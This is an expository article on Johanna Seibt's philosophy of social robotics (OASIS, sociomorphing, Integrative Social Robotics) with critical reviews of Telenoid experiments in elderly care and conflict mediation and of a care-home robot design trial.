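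Finally, OASIS describes the greeting from seven perspectives. The person who greets has three: what she is doing, how her partner will take it, and what counts as a greeting in their society. The partner has the same three, and an outside observer adds one. When the partner is a robot, it only simulates its three, and the person has to guess how much of the greeting it can register. The seven descriptions may diverge. Seibt calls it "sentimentalism" when the robot merely approximates an emotional response and the person believes that it has feelings.

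This is much more precise than saying that the robot "greets", but it is less clear how two researchers would agree on a rating. The definitions of the five modes depend on which parts of a process are functional, and Seibt concedes in her 2017 chapter that she is relying on an intuitive understanding of "functional".

### Sociomorphing and its critics

In *Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing* (2020), Seibt, Damholdt and Vestergaard argue that people who behave socially towards robots are often sociomorphing, which means perceiving non-human social capacities that the robot actually has. Researchers usually explain such behaviour as anthropomorphizing, the projection of human capacities onto a machine. Despite the paper's title, the claim is only that anthropomorphizing does not explain every case.

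An example from this work, cited by Zebrowski and McGraw (2022) in *Carving Up Participation*, makes the idea plausible. People can undress in front of a dog without shame. They treat the dog as a social partner but do not credit it with a human observer's point of view. Zebrowski and McGraw also quote the five conditions for sociomorphing: it is direct perception; it concerns non-human characteristics that resemble human social ones, perhaps only slightly; it arises in an interaction and guides it; it is typically preconscious; and the features perceived are actual ones, as judged by an external observer. Each form of sociomorphing goes with a type of "experienced sociality", so being with a robot feels different from being with a cat or a stranger.

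The last of the five conditions does the most to distinguish sociomorphing from projection, but it can be hard to apply. Zebrowski and McGraw recall the psychologist Sherry Turkle's first meeting with Cog, a robot at MIT. Its head turned to follow her, and she was embarrassed to find that this made her happy and that she was competing with another visitor for its attention. Cog did track her movements. Her feeling that it had noticed *her* seems to go beyond that, but it is hard to say where perception ended and projection began.

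Bisconti and Possati, in *Sociomorphing and an Actor-Network approach to Social Robotics*, argue that perceiving a robot's capacities and imagining them are never separable, and Turkle's experience gives them some support. Seibt's best answer is a way to test the distinction. People adapt what they say and do to what they expect a partner to take in, which linguists call recipient design. She proposes to use this as evidence of what capacities people ascribe to a robot. For instance, it could show that someone who talks to a robot in a friendly way still expects it to understand very little. But it would not rule out that the same person perceives some capacities and imagines others.

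Bisconti and Possati also object that OASIS still measures robots on a human scale. This seems right, since OASIS rates a robot's smile by its similarity to a human one. Seibt could reply that current designers try to copy human behaviour, and that measuring how far a copy falls short does not project anything onto it. However, such a scale would be less useful for a form of sociality unlike anything humans do.

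Bisconti and Possati also object that the framework covers only one person and one robot. In a nursing home, two residents may start talking because of a robot, or cuddle it together, so the robot changes how they relate to each other. Bisconti and Possati recommend actor-network theory, which treats people and things alike as participants in a network. In *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, Fischer, Seibt and colleagues had already given a reason not to rely on that theory: its categories are very general, and it offers no way to investigate what a person perceives and feels. The two approaches therefore seem to suit different questions.

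Others have taken up the concept selectively. Zebrowski and McGraw use it for robots with general intelligence but drop the theory of simulation. *Who is responsible?* (2025) recommends it to designers because people may blame robots that resemble particular human groups in the same unequal ways they blame those groups. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), Axelsson and Shevlin mention sociomorphism as a related concept but keep anthropomorphism as their main term. They cite a review by Damholdt and colleagues that found seven definitions of anthropomorphism in 57 studies. The dispute is therefore partly about words, because a broad enough definition of anthropomorphism would include sociomorphing.

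### Integrative Social Robotics

Seibt's method for developing robots, Integrative Social Robotics (ISR), responds to what she calls the "triple gridlock of description, evaluation, and regulation". Without a precise description of human-robot interaction, researchers cannot compare their studies or evaluate how robots affect people's well-being. Without such evaluations, governments have no sound basis for regulation. Existing rules prevent the long-term studies needed for a good description, so nobody knows, for example, whether people's friendliness towards robots lasts once the novelty wears off. Seibt presents this as an extension of David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma, that a society can often assess a technology only once it is too late to withdraw it.

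Seibt's *Educational Requirements for Positive Social Robotics* (2022) and the paper by Fischer and colleagues state the five principles of ISR in almost the same words:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Process | Developers produce social interactions, and the robot is what makes these possible. |
| Quality | Experts from every discipline relevant to the interaction take part from beginning to end. |
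| Ontological complexity | The team describes the interaction from first-, second- and third-person perspectives. |
| Context | The team keeps collecting feedback, because what an interaction is depends on its place, time and institution. This continues after the robot arrives, until a new normality has formed. |
| Values first | Values guide the whole process, and the application must satisfy the Non-Replacement Maxim. |

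The maxim is that "social robots may only do what humans should but cannot do." More exactly, a robot may offer only interactions that humans should carry out given some value, but cannot given some constraint. Everyone with a stake in the application decides together what the value and the constraint are. For example, a rescue robot in an unstable building clearly meets this standard.

The principles make ISR more demanding than user-centred design. A sex robot might satisfy its user, but under ISR society also has a say in whether it is acceptable. In the Goethe-Institut interview, Seibt asked what signal a fast-food chain would send by installing sales robots that look like attractive women. She does not think engineers can answer such questions after a short ethics course, or even a full year of study. She wants fully trained humanities researchers on the development team, and she opposes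 new combined degrees for now because they would give students only a patchwork of knowledge.

Seibt calls an application "culturally sustainable" if it promotes a value that ranks higher, in that setting, than any value it harms. Her example is a robot that helps nursing-home residents call their families. A resident may value this independence more than the contact with staff that she loses. "Positive" social robotics is more ambitious, because it promotes a value without disturbing the ranking of values in that type of setting. Her example is a genderless robot through which a human mediates a dispute, since human mediators should avoid triggering gender bias but usually cannot.

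The nursing-home example also shows a weakness in the maxim. Staff "cannot" offer continuous help there, but this may be because nobody has paid for more staff. If a tight budget counts as a constraint, the maxim permits much of the replacement that it seems to forbid. Fischer and colleagues admit that the maxim is far from clear-cut and say they intend it to start an ethical debate. It does require an institution to state its constraint openly, where others can challenge it. Whether that protects anyone depends on who takes part in the discussion and how much power they have.

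Seibt's general argument for putting values first is that, in a state of ignorance, pursuing ethical values is easier to justify than pursuing usefulness or profit. She acknowledges that this does not remove the ignorance, and that a team with good intentions can still be surprised by the results.

### Public views on AI

Seibt took her clearest political position in 2020, when she told the Goethe-Institut that she hoped societies would introduce and regulate social robots through democratic debate about values rather than leave this to the market. She also warned that people underestimate how learning algorithms could undermine the justification of political and legal decisions. Such decisions have rested on norms that experts establish by argument. A system that derives norms from the moral intuitions of non-experts, who may not be representative, would bypass that argument.

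She was blunter in the Bielefeld lecture. She described a technology executive who had said in 2017 that some ethical questions about AI would have to wait because nobody yet knew what they were dealing with. Seibt responded that this is a reason not to go ahead. She also said that society as a whole is being sentimental as long as people say robots can understand or experience things.

In a summer 2024 exchange with Marsiske about moral decisions, Seibt wrote that AI can help a football referee because fairness there is comparatively simple and one-dimensional. She contrasted this with deciding whether a kidney should go to a 35-year-old father who chain-smokes or to a 65-year-old star pianist who lives alone and is otherwise in excellent health. Age, health and family situation are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be offset against one another on a common scale. Such cases call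 for practical judgment, or *phronesis*. Seibt did not rule out that machines could exercise it, and she found some proposals for automating moral decisions convincing, including one by John Sullins.

Still, she believed and hoped that people would trust human decisions over machine decisions, "at least for a while". One reason was that AI systems for such decisions did not yet perform well enough. The other was existential. If she were to die because she was refused a kidney, she would rather a human being had made the decision, even a mistaken one. More accurate systems would not remove this second objection, but she thought that a generation growing up with robots might see it differently.

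She has raised several other questions without answering them, including whether to limit the AI in robots that seem social. In 2020 she asked why robots should not have rights if animals do, but also whether only beings with conscious experience should count as social agents and have rights. In 2024 she asked at what point we should attribute consciousness, or at least rights, to AI. *Is It Wrong to Kick Kickable?* (2025) applies her concept of sociomorphing to the moral status of robots.

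Seibt discussed autonomous weapons in a 2025 podcast interview, With's *Social War-bots?*. According to its description, the episode covers whether autonomous drones are social agents and what happens to mutual respect on the battlefield if we let robots kill. The description also lists meaningful human control, existential risk and the regulation of AI as topics she discusses, but it does not state her position on any of them.

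## Experiments and care-home trials

Experiments can support or undermine several of Seibt's claims about robots, including the claim in her theory that sociomorphing occurs and the assumption in her proposals that a genderless robot protects a mediator from gender bias. She has studied such questions with psychologists, anthropologists and negotiation researchers. Their two main experiments used the Telenoid, a robot that reproduces the voice and head movements of a human operator in another room.

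### Lunch with the Telenoid

*Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots* (Damholdt, Nørskov and colleagues, 2015) reports a pilot study at a rehabilitation centre in Jutland. Most earlier studies had measured people's attitudes only after they met a robot, so they couldn't show whether the meeting had changed those attitudes. The team therefore questioned 14 residents before and after. Their average age was about 75, ten were men, and staff considered all of them poor eaters. Each had lunch in their own room opposite the Telenoid, for about 30 minutes on up to three days, while an occupational therapist spoke through it. The team told seven residents that a person would operate the robot and told the other seven nothing. The team also planned a control group that would eat with a member of staff, but cancelled it because of recruitment problems and excluded its three participants.

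The team measured attitudes with its own questionnaire, the Attitudes towards Social Robots scale (ASOR-5). Its questions include whether people would take the Telenoid's advice about medication or store the robot in a broom cupboard, and whether it can be happy or has a right to electricity.

Attitudes did not change significantly on any of the five subscales that the team analysed, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The largest difference between the groups concerned practical dealings with the robot, such as trusting its advice. On average, residents who knew about the operator became 1.57 points more positive, and the others became 2.86 points more negative (p = 0.066; the paper's discussion section misprints this as 0.77). The authors conclude that information about how the robot works has a negligible influence, but the study was too small to show this. With seven people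 per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large. The observed difference was about 1.1 standard deviations.

Some changes in attitude were also correlated with personality. More extraverted residents tended to become more positive about having a close personal relationship with the robot (r = 0.619) and about relating to it emotionally (r = 0.581). More neurotic residents tended to become less willing to attribute a mind to it (r = −0.582). Here r compares two rankings, where 1 means they are in the same order, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

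These apparently strong correlations come from a table of 30, which compares each of five personality traits and a measure of anthropomorphic thinking with five subscales. Four were significant at the usual 5% level. If none of the 30 relationships were real, an average of 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 would still be significant by chance. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and the chance of four or more would be about 6%. The chance of four or more would probably be higher in practice, because the subscales overlap, which tends to make false positives cluster.

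The Bonferroni correction, a standard precaution, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0017 here. With 14 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.76 to pass, and none of the four does. The researchers chose not to correct because the study was small and exploratory, which is reasonable in a pilot as long as readers treat the results as ideas to test. Even if the study had tested only extraversion against a single subscale, the 95% confidence interval for r = 0.619 would run from roughly 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong.

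Another problem is that the figures on attributing a mind to the robot are inconsistent if they cover the same people. The average score of all 14 residents rose by 1.35 points, but the average changes reported for the two groups of seven are −0.43 and 0.29, which give an overall average of −0.07. Two of the four significant correlations involve this subscale.

The videos of the lunches are more useful for Seibt's philosophy. Residents hesitated at first but settled into polite conversation within minutes, and they continued even when the sound failed or the robot's head shook. At the second lunch, they often greeted the robot like someone they knew, and several gave it a name. One man, whom nobody had told about the operator, hoped it had had enough electricity and was not starving. When he dropped some food, he said he was no longer shy in front of the robot, because he knew it was only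 a robot there to help him.

This sounds like sociomorphing, since he treated the Telenoid as company without giving it a human appetite or a human observer's judgment. He may also have been joking. More seriously, the residents were in fact talking to a therapist, and those who knew this had reason to be polite. The team never asked the others what they believed, and Damholdt and colleagues concede that everyone may have guessed from the way the robot spoke. The pilot therefore cannot show how people behave towards a partner without a mind, which is the case Seibt's idea of asymmetric sociality describes.

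The authors suggest that attitudes change when people feel pulled towards conflicting actions, and that lunchtime conversation was too familiar to create such a conflict. If so, people may get used to a robot without thinking any better of robots, and experiments on changing attitudes will need more unusual situations.

### A robot as mediator

The genderless mediator is an application of "Fair Proxy Communication", Seibt and Vestergaard's 2018 proposal that people speak through a robot with no visible gender, age or ethnicity. Druckman, Adrian and colleagues, including Seibt, tried this in a much larger experiment (*Who is Best at Mediating a Social Conflict?*, 2021). They recruited 286 people at Aarhus and paired women with men. Each pair represented Sarah and Peter, the owners of a technology company, who were splitting it up because she wanted to work on diabetes and he on Alzheimer's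 disease. The hardest issue was a patent they could not divide. Each negotiator privately knew of an investor who might buy it, but they had to share this to discover that solution.

After 15 minutes of negotiation, each person had a 25-minute session with a mediator, and the pair then negotiated for up to 30 minutes more. The mediator was a Telenoid, a human or a computer screen. All three followed the same software script, which contained questions about obstacles, forecasts of likely outcomes and advice. A control group took a five-minute break instead. The shared script makes the comparison between the three mediators fairly clean, but the control group had less time to think as well as no mediation.

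The paper gives group sizes in pairs, but they add up to 254, and 286 participants can form at most 143 pairs. The figures must be numbers of people, so the analysis seems to have covered 127 pairs: 42 with the Telenoid, 42 with a human, 22 with the screen and 21 without mediation.

The Telenoid did better than a human mediator, although the researchers had expected the two to do about equally well. Pairs who used it reached more agreements, and more of these were integrative, meaning that they benefited both sides instead of dividing up losses. Negotiators who used the Telenoid were also the most satisfied with their results, at 5.11 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.82 for the screen, 4.55 for the human and 3.92 for the control group.

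The Telenoid's advantage over the human mediator is less certain than these results suggest. The reported p-value for the difference in the number of agreements is 0.032, but the test statistic (z = 1.9) gives about 0.057 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test is hard to justify because the authors had predicted no difference. The p-value for integrative agreements is 0.054. The Telenoid did not produce significantly more agreements than the screen, although it did produce more integrative ones.

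The difference is clearer for solutions that the negotiators invented themselves, such as keeping the company together and working on Peter's project for five years and then on Sarah's. Half of these solutions came from Telenoid pairs and 29% from the equally large group with a human mediator. Druckman and colleagues suggest that the robot's novelty stimulated divergent thinking, the search for several original answers to one problem. The participants had never met such a robot, and it combines features of living and non-living things. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they proposed doing so by having human mediators encourage divergent thinking or by using a different robot. If novelty is the cause, the benefit may disappear once people are used to robot mediators.

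The results are less encouraging for Fair Proxy Communication itself. Negotiators did not think the Telenoid led to fairer agreements than the other mediators. They rated agreements as fairer when the human mediator was a man or the Telenoid spoke with a man's voice, and women especially preferred male mediators. A neutral face evidently does not remove gender bias when the voice still sounds male or female. This weakens one of Seibt's main examples of positive social robotics, at least until someone tests it with a neutral voice.

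Adrian, Druckman and Vestergaard continued this work without Seibt in *Impacts of a Robot Mediator on the Negotiation Process* (2026), listed in Aarhus University's *Research output*. They studied the process of negotiation rather than its results, and any explanation for the inventive agreements would have to come from that process. The 2021 paper had already called for an analysis of what the negotiators said to each other after mediation.

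### Deliberating in the presence of robots

Neither experiment was designed to find out in detail what being with the robot was like. In *Ethical Deliberation in the Presence of Robots* (2025), also listed by Aarhus University, Damholdt, Vestergaard, Quick and Seibt studied what people experience when they discuss an ethical question while robots are present. They used heterophenomenology, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Researchers using this method treat people's descriptions of their experience as evidence of how things seem to them, but leave open whether things are that way.

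This suits OASIS, which keeps the participant's perspective separate from the observer's. If a participant reports that a robot seemed attentive, the researcher can record the remark without agreeing that the robot paid attention or dismissing the remark as a mistake. Participants can also describe a kind of company that no questionnaire item covers.

If sociomorphing is typically preconscious, however, people may be unable to report it directly. They may also describe a robot in human terms only because they have no other terms. Researchers using this method therefore need to compare people's reports with their behaviour, such as recipient design.

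### Three robot uses in a care home

Integrative Social Robotics takes considerable resources to carry out in full, so Fischer and colleagues tried a "light" version on SMOOTH, a Danish project to design a robot for the Ølby care centre in Køge. SMOOTH's engineers had used ordinary user-centred methods, including a 24-hour observation of the home, interviews and focus groups. At a workshop in Vienna in 2018, specialists in psychiatry, ethics, sociology and design commented on three uses of the robot, then answered written questions about each of the five principles. Seibt was the study's second author and the specialists were co-authors, so the evaluation was not independent.

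The three uses were collecting laundry and rubbish, serving drinks, and guiding residents to meals. The user-centred work had already changed the plans. The robot was originally meant to prevent dehydration by serving water, but the observers found that none of the residents drank water and that staff knew exactly what each resident liked. The team decided to have the robot serve coffee between meals instead, hoping residents would stay in the common room and talk.

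The principle that designers create interactions, not robots, drew attention to the way the robot would turn its back on people when serving them coffee, because it carried the drinks behind it. Putting the drinks in front would have required another laser scanner, which cost about €5,000. The philosophers also objected that residents might find it undignified to get their coffee from a machine that collected rubbish.

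The team found it especially useful to describe an interaction from several perspectives. This led them to ask whom the robot was for, and they realised they had designed it mainly around the staff's work. A resident whom a robot takes to lunch might feel second-class if her neighbour gets a human guide, so they suggested that residents take turns. They also noticed how often caregivers touched residents to reassure them, which the robot could not do. To partly compensate, it might sing or show family photographs.

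The same principle was hard to apply to residents with dementia, who often could not say how they experienced a robot. The psychiatrist recommended a human-like or animal-like shape because residents would recognise it, but caregivers, relatives and two residents in a focus group preferred a robot that did not look human. The context principle added less because much of it had already come up, and the team still did not know which contexts mattered most.

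Putting values first caused the most difficulty. The engineers estimated that the three tasks took about 31.5 working hours a day in a home with 50 residents, and that three leased robots and one extra caregiver could save over a million kroner a year. But the robot would be doing what staff already did, which appears to violate the Non-Replacement Maxim. Fischer and colleagues pointed out that 73% of Danish municipalities reported a shortage of qualified care workers, so the maxim's condition that humans "cannot" do the work might be met in practice. The savings also depended on one robot doing all three jobs, which the objection about coffee and rubbish had made doubtful.

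The participants found that the principles do not tell a team which disciplines it needs most or how to rank competing values. The paper defends this gap by drawing on process ontology, arguing that values exist in the performance of valuable interactions, so people have to discover how to rank them by working together on a particular case. This argument connects the method to Seibt's metaphysics but makes it difficult to test, because if a short trial disappoints, the method's supporters can say that only the full process would have worked. The trial also had no comparison group. An ethicist and a psychiatrist might have raised the same concerns without the five principles, although inviting them is one of ISR's recommendations.

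### What each method can establish

A questionnaire is the easiest way to compare many people and robots, provided its items measure what they are supposed to. In a 2016 conference abstract, a year after the pilot had relied on ASOR-5, Damholdt, Olesen and colleagues were still planning to validate it. Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss (2024), in *Attitudes towards Social Robots (ASOR)*, later tested the scale with videos of four robots, starting from Seibt's idea of sociomorphing. People rated the robots slightly differently, as expected, but the statistics and the participants' comments showed that the scale had limitations. A deeper problem for Seibt's purposes is that someone who agrees that a robot can be happy might mean human happiness or something that merely resembles it, and the answer doesn't show which. Damholdt, Vestergaard and colleagues, including Seibt, proposed a less leading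 method, in which people describe their first impression of a robot in three words of their own.

A controlled experiment can show that a robot causes a difference, as the mediation study did by keeping the script constant, but it cannot by itself show which feature of the robot was responsible. Interviews and recordings can suggest an explanation and show how people make sense of a robot, but they usually cover few people and leave more room for interpretation. A design trial can reveal questions that engineers have missed, but only a working robot in the home could show whether the residents would be better off.

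Asymmetric sociality needs a harder test than either Telenoid experiment, because in both a person was speaking through the robot. Researchers would have to use an autonomous robot, make sure participants knew it was autonomous, and continue the experiment long enough for the novelty to wear off.
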